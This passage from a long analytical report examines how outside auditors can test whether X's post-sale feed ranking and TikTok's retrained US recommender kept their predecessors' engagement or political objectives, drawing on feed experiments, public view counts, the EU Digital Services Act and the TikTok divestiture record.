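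Automated accounts suit comparisons over time because an auditor can run the same instructions again after a change, whereas people's habits drift. However, they mainly show which inputs the recommender uses. If an account clicks on cooking videos and then gets more of them, the system is using clicks to choose recommendations. A recommender trained to increase full viewings would do this as well as one trained to increase clicks, because clicks help to predict viewings. A thousand accounts are also too few to noticeably change a large platform's training data, so an auditor cannot use them to test whether clicks affect retraining.

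*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of these audits, that algorithms reflect preferences learned from users in general. A new account might see more right-leaning posts because X favours them, or because people on X engage with them more.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) reports that about half of the posts in X's timelines come from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed of followed accounts contains none of these posts, so comparing the two feeds combines the effect of ranking with the effect of choosing from a much larger pool.

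### Feeds recorded by real users

Volunteers or paid participants can also record their own feeds, usually with a browser extension. This shows researchers what real people see, though the people who agree to take part may not be typical users.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used volunteers' data to measure how ranking changed the visibility of the accounts each person followed. For 51 far-left participants, ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 42.6%). The estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, but its interval included zero. A feed can therefore favour the right overall but favour the left for left-wing users.

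Milli and colleagues added a survey, which makes their audit more informative about the target. In February 2023, less than four months after the sale, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations:

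| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Partisanship and hostility to the other side were both 0.24 standard deviations higher in ranked tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

Political tweets therefore help distinguish between two possible objectives. A system optimised for users' stated preferences should not have picked political tweets that users wanted less than those in the chronological feed, whereas one optimised for engagement could easily have done so. The feed did pick such tweets, which is fairly good evidence that it still served engagement after the sale, but a successor that merely copied the earlier feed would have made the same choices. Nobody had run the same survey before the sale,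 so we also cannot tell whether the gap had changed.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers looked at each feed at only one point in time.

### Switching the feed on and off

Outsiders can randomise which feed people use if the platform offers a choice. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The main sample was 4,965 people.

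A smaller group recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher and its share of liberal posts 1.0 point higher, while its share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 points lower.

Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right. People who switched it on were 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party identification and hostility between parties did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions.

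The accounts people followed help explain this asymmetry. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative political activists. If they had viewed the chronological feed at the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9.0 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

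The experiment found effects that can outlast the algorithm. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. The estimate of 9.0 points is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5.

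This persistence makes comparisons over time harder. Suppose 10% of the posts in a chronological feed are conservative and 20% of those in the ranked feed are, an amplification of 100%. A year later, users have followed many of the accounts the algorithm recommended, and the chronological figure has risen to 16%. If the ranked figure is still 20%, amplification has fallen to 25%, although nobody has changed the ranking. (These figures are invented.)

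The experiment measures the feed's effect on people, and the recorded posts show what ranking promotes. Neither shows whether the ranking comes from copying or from pursuing a target, because both feeds people could choose came from the platform as it was, with the same training data and target.

### Public view counts

Anyone can record how many views and likes a post receives without recruiting users or creating many accounts. As with clicks in a platform's logs, like counts alone do not reveal whether X showed a post more often or readers liked it more. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* acknowledges this problem in its own Twitter data, which predate the platform's public view counts.

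Graham and Andrejevic (2024) used both kinds of count to look for a change around 13 July 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump for president. They compared Musk's account with other prominent political accounts from January to October:

| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for the other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Retweets | 238% | 152% |
| Likes | 186% | 130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) describes how researchers first used a statistical test for sudden shifts, which located the break in mid-July. They then used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in the comparison accounts from the change in Musk's. This isolates special treatment only if his account would otherwise have changed by as much as the others did.

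That assumption is doubtful here because someone tried to assassinate Trump on the same day, and Musk's endorsement was major news. The Pixel Envy blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that the paper had not been peer reviewed and never mentioned the assassination attempt. It also notes that the five Democratic accounts in the party comparison belonged to politicians, while the five Republican ones belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

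More than exposure seems to have changed. If the percentages describe the same posts, likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk (2.86/2.38) and 46% for the others (2.30/1.57). Readers may have become more responsive after the news, or X may have shown the posts to friendlier readers. Public counts do not show who saw a post, so we cannot tell which.

The evidence of a party advantage was weaker. According to Iyer, Republican accounts gained about 952,000 more views per post than we would expect based on Democratic accounts, but there was no significant partisan difference in retweets. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody outside the company can know for certain whether X changed its system.

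Even proof that a platform boosted one account would be little evidence of its recommender's general objective. Graham and Andrejevic mention reports that about 80 engineers worked to boost Musk's posts in 2023, after one of his Super Bowl tweets did worse than one by Joe Biden. A platform can add such an exception to a formula that still rewards engagement for everyone else.

### Did the target change under the new owner?

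Four of the studies compared the political content of ranked and chronological feeds:

| Study | Period | Measured for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | April to August 2020 | Legislators' tweets | Right amplified more in six of seven countries |
| Duskin and colleagues | Around November 2022 | Authors in 18 accounts' feeds | Small shift to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Posts shown to US users | Conservative posts promoted more than liberal ones |
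| Morosini and colleagues | November 2024 | Posts shown to 1,120 automated accounts | Right-leaning posts amplified, left-leaning ones not significantly |

The rightward tilt therefore predates Musk, so finding it after the sale is not evidence that he introduced a new target. It doesn't prove that the old objective was inherited either, since the tilt could also persist because a retrained system copied the old one's behaviour or had a new target that favours the same posts. X's published ranking formulas, discussed earlier, are better evidence that the engagement target survived.

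We also can't tell from these studies whether the tilt grew. They measured different things among different users, and only the first was large enough to give precise estimates for particular parties. Even if a consistent series of measurements showed growth, there would be several possible explanations besides a new target.

One is that users left. Iyer reports that more than 700,000 people moved from X to its rival Bluesky within a few weeks of the 2024 election. Suppose conservatives like 20% of conservative posts and 5% of liberal ones, and liberals do the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both kinds of post get likes on 12.5% of displays to a random user. If liberals leave until three-quarters of the remaining users are conservative, the rates become 16.25% for conservative posts and 8.75% for liberal ones. A recommender that ranked by likes would now favour conservative posts for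 a new user whose politics it did not know. It would do so because it still pursued its old target. (These figures are invented.)

Moderation also changed. Graham and Andrejevic note that X readmitted people whom Twitter had banned for spreading harmful or false information. These people's posts could then be ranked, and even an unchanged ranker would have recommended some of them. Users who stayed may also have posted differently because the audience had changed or because they had learned which posts the feed promoted. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one on the same day removes part of these effects, but not for posts from accounts that users do not follow.

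The timing of a change in feeds could help to rule out some explanations for it. Audiences and authors usually change over weeks or months, whereas a new ranking formula can take effect at once. If an auditor had run the same automated accounts every day for a year and their feeds had changed sharply on a day without major news, the most likely cause would be a change to the system. The auditor still could not tell whether engineers had altered the formula, the candidate sources or a filter.

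Outsiders can also watch for cases that help distinguish inherited behaviour from an inherited objective, such as a new kind of post that gets many likes per view but is unlike anything the predecessor promoted. If the feed soon shows such posts widely, copying alone becomes a less convincing explanation, although the early likes may come mostly from the posters' own followers.

### What a causal audit requires

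In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) say that before claiming one thing caused another, an auditor has to specify the intervention (what the auditor changes), the outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number.

They group existing audits by what the auditor changes. An auditor might change the recommendations and observe how users respond, as Gauthier and colleagues did by assigning feeds, or change other users' data and observe how one person reacts. Using automated accounts, an auditor might also change a user's own reactions and observe what the system recommends next.

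One of their metrics, *reachability*, belongs to the last group. In its simplest form, it is the highest probability of being recommended item $j$ next that a user could achieve by responding differently to the current recommendations:

$$\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\big[P(A_{t+1}=j\mid \text{do}(O_t=f(A_t)))\big]$$

Here $A_t$ is what the system recommends at step $t$, $O_t$ is the user's feedback on it, and $f$ is a rule for giving feedback. "Do" means the auditor sets the feedback instead of observing it. If Ana could still almost never reach knife-skills videos in the cooking app, however she behaved, the cause might be the candidate selection stage or missing data, and her own history would be a less likely cause.

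Sharma and colleagues give one method of computing such metrics for auditors who can inspect the model and another for those who can only query it. Even querying is difficult on a live platform because, as Morosini and colleagues point out, an outsider cannot run the system again for the same user with different inputs. Each comparison therefore needs fresh accounts, and enough of them to average out random variation.

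In these terms, the interventions in the four-way retraining experiment are changes to the training data and the target. Outsiders can change an account's behaviour or a feed setting, but only the platform can make those two changes.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

European law could give researchers some of the missing information. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers them two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

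Under Article 40(12), qualifying researchers can obtain data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts, in real time where technically possible. This would make work like Graham and Andrejevic's more complete, since X's restrictions limited the data they could collect. But public counts would still be hard to interpret.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for X is Ireland's. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it asks the platform for the data. The research must concern *systemic risks* in the EU, such as effects on elections, and the researcher must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create serious security problems.

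The most useful data to request about inheritance would be results of past experiments, records of which versions the company launched, and measurements from any control group it had kept on a chronological feed. The article gives researchers access to data but does not oblige a platform to train new models for them, so it would not by itself produce the four-way retraining experiment. Article 40(3) lets regulators, but not researchers, demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it.

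The detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025, and none of the X studies described here used this new route. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026, Morosini and colleagues still wrote that platforms rarely grant access to the internal workings of their algorithms.

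### How much outside evidence can support

| Strength | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can establish | Ranking gives some kinds of post more reach than a chronological feed does | Both feeds recorded at the same time for the same users, or feeds assigned at random |
| Can establish | Using the ranked feed changes people's opinions or whom they follow | Random assignment and a survey or record of followed accounts |
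| Can suggest | The feed serves engagement more than users' stated preferences | Posts on which the two disagree |
| Can suggest | Someone changed the system on a particular date | A sharp break in repeated measurements, with no major news and suitable comparison accounts |
| Can suggest | The successor does more than copy | Rapid promotion of engaging posts unlike those the predecessor favoured |
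| Cannot show | Whether a resemblance comes from old logs or an old target | Retraining with the data and target varied separately |
| Cannot show | Which part of the pipeline changed | Component swaps or internal records |
| Cannot show | What the owner intended | Internal documents or testimony |

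## The claims about TikTok's retrained US algorithm

In January 2026, a new company with mostly American owners took over TikTok's US service and promised to retrain its recommender on American users' data. Supporters of the deal see the retraining as a safeguard against Chinese influence, but critics doubt that it is. To judge the promise, we need to know which old target the retraining is supposed to remove and which parts of the system it covers.

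### The law and the deal

In 2024, the US Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance, the Chinese company that created it, gave up control of its US operations. Under the law, the president must determine that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the US service and former affiliates such as ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, quotes this condition.

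President Trump endorsed a plan in September 2025, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* gives the terms the venture made public. The investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the cloud company Oracle each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board, which also includes Shou Chew, TikTok's global chief executive.

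The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm on U.S. user data". It also said it would keep the algorithm in Oracle's US cloud, review the source code with Oracle's help, and make its own decisions about content moderation. TikTok's global business would continue to manage advertising, e-commerce and marketing in the United States.

The announcement does not mention a licence, but according to Legis1, which summarises an analysis by the Congressional Research Service, the venture licenses a copy of the algorithm. Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV* reports that ByteDance would keep the full intellectual property rights to the algorithm, according to a staff memo of December 2025. The licence's terms could limit which parts of the recommender the venture may change. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the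 Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, urged Congress to demand more openness about the agreement.

### From "will retrain" to "has revised"

Official descriptions of the retraining changed over six months:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Status of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | The venture's announcement | The venture "will" retrain it |
| February | A TikTok spokeswoman | Nothing has changed since the new investors took over |
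| 6 March | A letter from the venture's general counsel | The venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" it |
| 16 July | The summary at the top of the Justice Department opinion | The venture "has revised" it |

The spokeswoman's statement comes from an NPR report on KIOS, *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary*. It could be consistent with the letter, because the venture may have started retraining in late February or early March, or the spokeswoman may not have counted a routine refresh as a change to the algorithm. The Justice Department relied on the March letter, so its July wording does not independently confirm that the work was finished.

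A routine refresh, in which the venture retrains the algorithm on newer American logs without changing the training target, might be enough to fulfil the January promise.

According to Legis1, the Trump administration says the deal requires retraining the recommendation *models* that use US user data, with monitoring by trusted US security partners. How much of the system this covers depends on whether TikTok uses prediction models with a separate formula or a policy trained on a reward, which the public statements do not specify.

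### Would retraining remove the engagement target?

One old target is engagement, meaning how much people watch and interact. Aliyeva's *U.S. accused TikTok of experimenting on children* describes evidence from a New York State lawsuit. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok tested Algo Refresh, a feature for resetting recommendations, by giving some users a working version and others a version that did nothing. TikTok then allegedly compared how long the two groups stayed on the platform, how they interacted with content, and how the change affected advertising revenue.

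TikTok told Reuters that the allegations misrepresent how Algo Refresh works. If accurate, they show what TikTok measured when it tested a feature, but not how it ranked videos. They would still be relevant, because the measures a company uses to judge new versions are among the six places where an old target can persist after retraining.

Retraining on US logs is no reason to expect the engagement target to disappear. The logs presumably record how long Americans watch and what they like or share, as they did before the sale. If engineers keep the old labels, the retrained model will learn what keeps Americans watching, perhaps better than the old one did. The venture has not claimed to have removed the target, and in its announcement it does not promise new labels, a new ranking formula or new criteria for launching a model, so the target has probably survived.

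A rival bidding group led by the businessman Frank McCourt had proposed such a change. According to *Procedural Motions*, a 2026 court filing against the deal by Tan, Reid and Doe, the group wanted the app to stop trying to hold people's attention endlessly and to encourage "more intentional actions". The group would have had to decide which actions counted as intentional, label them in the logs and reward them in the ranking, since new data alone would not have produced the change.

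New York alleges that the effects of Algo Refresh, which resets a user's feed, were only temporary. A system optimised for engagement would produce this result if the reset deleted the user's history but the user's later activity reflected the same tastes. The return of a familiar feed therefore would not show that the reset had failed to delete anything.

### Would retraining remove political control?

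The other alleged target is political. In a letter to the venture, US senator Markey (2026) recalls that critics had warned ByteDance could promote misinformation about elections or health, or remove content that supports the Uyghurs or criticises China. These warnings concern what ByteDance could do. An investigator testing whether retraining removed a political tilt would also need evidence of how large the tilt was before the sale.

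The effect of retraining would depend on where in the system the political control was. Suppose a video app has a rule that cuts a protest video's score to a tenth. Over 10,000 requests, the app shows that video 100 times and a cooking video 9,900 times. People watch the protest video to the end on 30% of displays and the cooking video on 20%, so the logs contain 30 full viewings of one and 1,980 of the other. A new owner then retrains the model on these logs to predict full viewings. (All the numbers are invented.)

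| What the owner does | Protest video's score | Cooking video's score | Video ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule, trains only on displays | 0.03 | 0.20 | Cooking |
| Removes the rule, trains only on displays | 0.30 | 0.20 | Protest |
| Removes the rule, counts unshown videos as rejections | 0.003 | 0.198 | Cooking |

If the owner keeps the rule, the retrained model correctly predicts that people will watch the protest video, but the rule still pushes it down. Someone who inspected only the model would find nothing wrong. Removing the rule solves the problem if the model learns only from videos that were shown. If the model counts unshown videos as rejections, the protest video stays at the bottom even though no part of the system still has a political aim. The successor has then inherited the predecessor's behaviour but not its objective.

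If the rule had removed the protest video completely, the new model would have no data on it, and continued training could carry over a low estimate from the old weights.

Retraining might be better at undoing political promotion than political suppression. If a rule had pushed unpopular propaganda into people's feeds, the logs would show that it was often displayed but rarely watched. Once the rule was gone, a model trained on those logs would learn to rank the propaganda lower. YouTube Music's ranker learned to rank new releases lower when engineers boosted ones that attracted too few clicks. But if the propaganda had changed what people liked to watch, the model would learn their new tastes.

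Restricting the training data to Americans does not solve these problems. If someone had tilted the American feed, the American logs would contain the effects. Logs from a country with an untilted feed might be less affected, though they would describe different users. Logs of Americans' responses to randomly chosen videos would be better still. The phrase "U.S. user data" specifies whose behaviour the venture uses, but not which system chose the videos they saw. If nothing had changed by February, even the logs from the venture's first weeks record responses to videos ranked by ByteDance's system.

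Retraining may therefore preserve political control, weaken it or leave a trace of it in the data, and public information does not show which is most likely. Retraining could remove the control completely only if it replaced every component that contained the control and the new data did not reintroduce it.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The opinion of 16 July addresses whether federal employees may use TikTok on government devices. A separate 2022 law bars them from using TikTok or any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or an entity ByteDance owns. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concludes that the ban does not cover the new version.

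The opinion first rejects the idea that the ban applies just because the app looks and works as it did before. It then argues that ByteDance does not provide the new version, since an independent company runs it. It also argues that ByteDance did not develop the new version, because that company is "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommendation algorithm, which the opinion considers the app's most critical software component. It concludes that attributing the app's "current, operative codebase" to ByteDance would be inaccurate. Finally, it interprets "owned" to mean a controlling stake, which ByteDance's 19.9% is not.

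The step from retraining to the codebase is technically doubtful, because engineers can retrain a model every day without editing the code. The letter's word "updating" may cover changes to the code, but the opinion does not identify any. It also does not explain how much of the algorithm a company must revise to become its developer. If any revision were enough, one routine refresh might qualify. A lawyer could reply that "developed" in a statute need not mean what engineers mean by it, and that whoever produces the current working version can reasonably count as its developer.

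Even if the legal argument is right, it only addresses who made the software. The opinion also considers data security, relying on the general counsel's statements that the venture keeps users' data in Oracle's cloud and bars ByteDance's staff from retrieving it directly. But keeping the data there doesn't prevent a recommender from ranking videos by the formula it used before the sale. The opinion does not examine what the retrained model predicts, how the system combines the predictions, or what the venture wants the feed to achieve.

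The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion takes its facts about the retraining from a letter that AnnaLou Tirol, the venture's general counsel, sent to the White House on 6 March. The Office had advised in February that the ban would no longer apply if the facts showed that the earlier risks were gone, and on 10 March it accepted the letter as showing this. The opinion acknowledges that its reading of "ownership" could be questioned if the facts did not support the conclusion that American investors control the venture. Anyone who cites the opinion as evidence that the retraining worked is therefore relying on the company's own account, which the Office used to decide whether the ban still applied.

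### What Senator Markey asked

Markey's letter of 29 May, seven weeks before the opinion, bears much more directly on inheritance. Markey asks Adam Presser, who runs the venture, how many models it will retrain and whether they include the core recommendation algorithm. He also asks which kinds of user data the venture will use, when it will put the new models into service, and whether any data about users or models will flow back to ByteDance.

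Markey also asks whether ByteDance licenses the functions that find candidate videos, filter them, classify content, rank videos or assemble the feed. For each licensed model, he asks whether ByteDance or the venture will design, train and fine-tune it. Complete answers, which he requested by 18 June, would show which components had changed and which still came from ByteDance.

Markey also asks whether ByteDance transferred a copy of the code once or will continue to oversee it. A single transfer would leave ByteDance with less influence than a regular supply of updates. Either way, he argues, the licence is the kind of continuing relationship Congress wanted to prohibit.

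The venture's review of source code could in principle find a political rule that retraining would leave in place. But Markey cites a 2024 court declaration in which a Justice Department official put TikTok's code at about two billion lines and said, using an estimate from Oracle, that a review would take three years. The official also thought a review could not establish whether the platform would use its features for harmless commercial purposes. For example, a reviewer could not tell whether a line of code that lowers the score of "category 417" is harmless without knowing which videos the classifier puts in that category.

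Some further questions would help to locate an old target:

- What do the labels count as success, and what values does the ranking formula give to each prediction?
- Did the venture start from ByteDance's model weights, or does it use an old model as a teacher?
- Do the training data include logs from before the sale, and has the venture collected any random displays?
- Which measures must a new model improve, or at least not reduce, before the venture will launch it?

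MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, also doubt that retraining is enough. They argue that political bias might be so deeply embedded in the algorithm that training on US data would not remove it, and warn that the licence might forbid the venture from altering controls that the Chinese government requires.

The hypothetical protest video supports the argument about embedded bias, particularly if the bias is in a rule or filter outside the model. The argument is weaker for bias in the model's weights, because training from scratch would discard those weights. MacCarthy and Schonander compare the problem to concerns about the Chinese language models from DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can alter. That comparison applies best if the venture continued training from ByteDance's weights.

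Their point about the licence does not depend on how the algorithm works. They expect the venture would try to remove any propaganda if the licence allowed it, so the outcome could depend on the licence's terms. They want the venture to publish those terms and to let independent researchers test the feed, under rules like those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Political videos around the January outage

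A few days after the sale, users began to accuse the new owners of suppressing videos that criticised Trump or the immigration agency ICE. This allegation differed from the one that had motivated the law. If it were true, the suppression would have a new political target, which ByteDance's old logs would not explain.

Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026) reports a test by eight academics, four of them connected with New York University's CSMaP. They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that mentioned ICE, Trump, Jeffrey Epstein, or Alex Pretti and Renee Good, two people shot dead in Minneapolis. For comparison, they counted posts containing the non-political words "recipe" and "oscar", and they added up the views for each group. According to the NPR report, the analysis covered more than 100,000 videos.

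The non-political words helped distinguish political suppression from a technical fault. If the new owners had suppressed political posts, the number of those posts should have fallen while the number of recipe posts stayed about the same, whereas a technical fault should have reduced both. On 25 January, the day of a reported outage, the number of posts on every topic dropped to almost zero. Posts about ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later. Views of political and non-political videos also fell, then began to recover.

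This is good evidence against a large, lasting suppression of all posts on those topics, but much weaker evidence against selective suppression. Suppose, with invented figures, that one-tenth of the views of ICE videos go to posts that criticise the agency in a particular way. If the platform halved those posts' reach, total views of ICE videos would fall by only 5%, which ordinary changes in the news could easily hide. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed suppression of anti-Trump posts, especially if the platform had promoted pro-Trump posts with the same keywords.

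The researchers had no access to users' For You feeds, the personalised recommendations at the centre of the dispute. Total views also depend on both the number of posts and how many views each one gets, so if people could not upload videos during the outage, views of new videos would have fallen even if the recommender had not changed.

The results also cannot show whether retraining worked, because they cover only the first week after the sale, and the spokeswoman's statement suggests that the algorithm had not changed by then. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, told NPR that outsiders could detect a massive change, such as the removal of all political content, but that subtle changes were "nearly impossible" to detect without more data.

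An outage can change a feed sharply even if nobody has altered the model or its target. Tan and colleagues allege that irrelevant foreign videos flooded users' feeds after the sale, and cite a user who reported seeing only videos in Russian. The venture attributed the problems to an outage at an Oracle data centre.

### Continuing ties to ByteDance

Politico published an investigation of the venture on 9 October 2026. According to MeNow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), the investigation found that TikTok's US employees still work regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and detecting dangerous content. They also reportedly still use Lark, ByteDance's messaging software. MeNow stresses that the investigation presents no proof that Chinese authorities currently control TikTok's recommendations or see American users' data. TikTok says it has specific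 protections for both its data and its algorithm.

Shared work gives ByteDance's staff an opportunity to influence the recommender, but it is not evidence that they pursue a political target. It may matter more for the engagement target. If the same teams continue to design features and judge them by the same measures, the recommender could keep that target even if nobody tries to preserve it.

Tan and two other plaintiffs make more specific allegations in their lawsuit against Trump and the acting attorney general. Two of the plaintiffs are software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors, and the third is a former ByteDance employee suing as John Doe. They allege that ByteDance and the venture share machine-learning models, software and staff, and that the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app by itself. They also allege that the two companies jointly approve new features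 and that ByteDance receives aggregated data about American users.

The allegation about shared models matters most here. If the venture's feed depends on models that ByteDance trains, the venture could retrain its own ranker on US data and still receive candidates or content labels from ByteDance. The filing does not specify which models the companies share, so we cannot tell whether they affect the feed.

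The filing also quotes TikTok's argument from 2024, when the company was challenging the law, that new engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain and develop it. TikTok had an interest in making a separation sound difficult. But if its estimate was roughly right, the venture could probably retrain the models long before its own engineers could safely redesign the rest of the pipeline.

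No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* follows the case, which began in a federal appeals court in Washington on 5 March 2026. In May, the government asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and lacked standing. On 20 July, the court left that request to the judges who will consider the merits. As of 16 November, the docket showed no decision on the request. A ruling that the deal broke the law would not by itself show what the recommender optimises, because the law prohibits cooperation over the algorithm whatever its objective.

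Kommersant, citing the news site The Information, reports that TikTok was due to take part in a House select committee's public round table on 15 December. The topics were to include possible Chinese influence over the algorithm. The venture's security chief, Will Farrell, had been due to speak at a similar event in August, but the company withdrew.

### Tests that would decide the claims

The platform would have to run most of these tests or open its records to an independent auditor. To test for a political target, the auditor would need to compare videos that are equally engaging but differ in their political message, since a system that optimizes only for engagement should treat them alike.

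| Claim | Evidence offered | Test that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The venture has retrained the algorithm | Its announcement and its general counsel's letter | Dated records of each component, its starting weights and its training logs |
| ByteDance did not develop the current version | Office of Legal Counsel, relying on the letter | A record of who wrote and changed the code, and a legal ruling on what "developed" means |
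| The engagement target has survived | No promise to change it, and disputed allegations about tests in 2023 | Inspection of the labels, ranking formula and launch measures, then requests on which engagement and users' stated preferences disagree |
| Retraining has removed any political control by ByteDance | The promise to use US data, keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud and review the code | Component swaps for rules, filters and classifiers, then the four-way experiment with and without any political rule found |
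| Political bias could survive retraining | MacCarthy and Schonander's argument about embedded bias and the licence | The licence terms, and matched political videos shown at random, with a comparison of their appeal and their ordinary reach |
| The new owners suppress political content | Users' reports, with no sign of broad suppression in Good Authority's analysis | For You feeds recorded before and after the sale, with posts sorted by political position as well as topic |
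| ByteDance still helps to operate the algorithm | Allegations by Tan and colleagues, and Politico's findings as reported by MeNow | Records of who trains, updates and approves each model, and a court ruling on whether this counts as cooperation |
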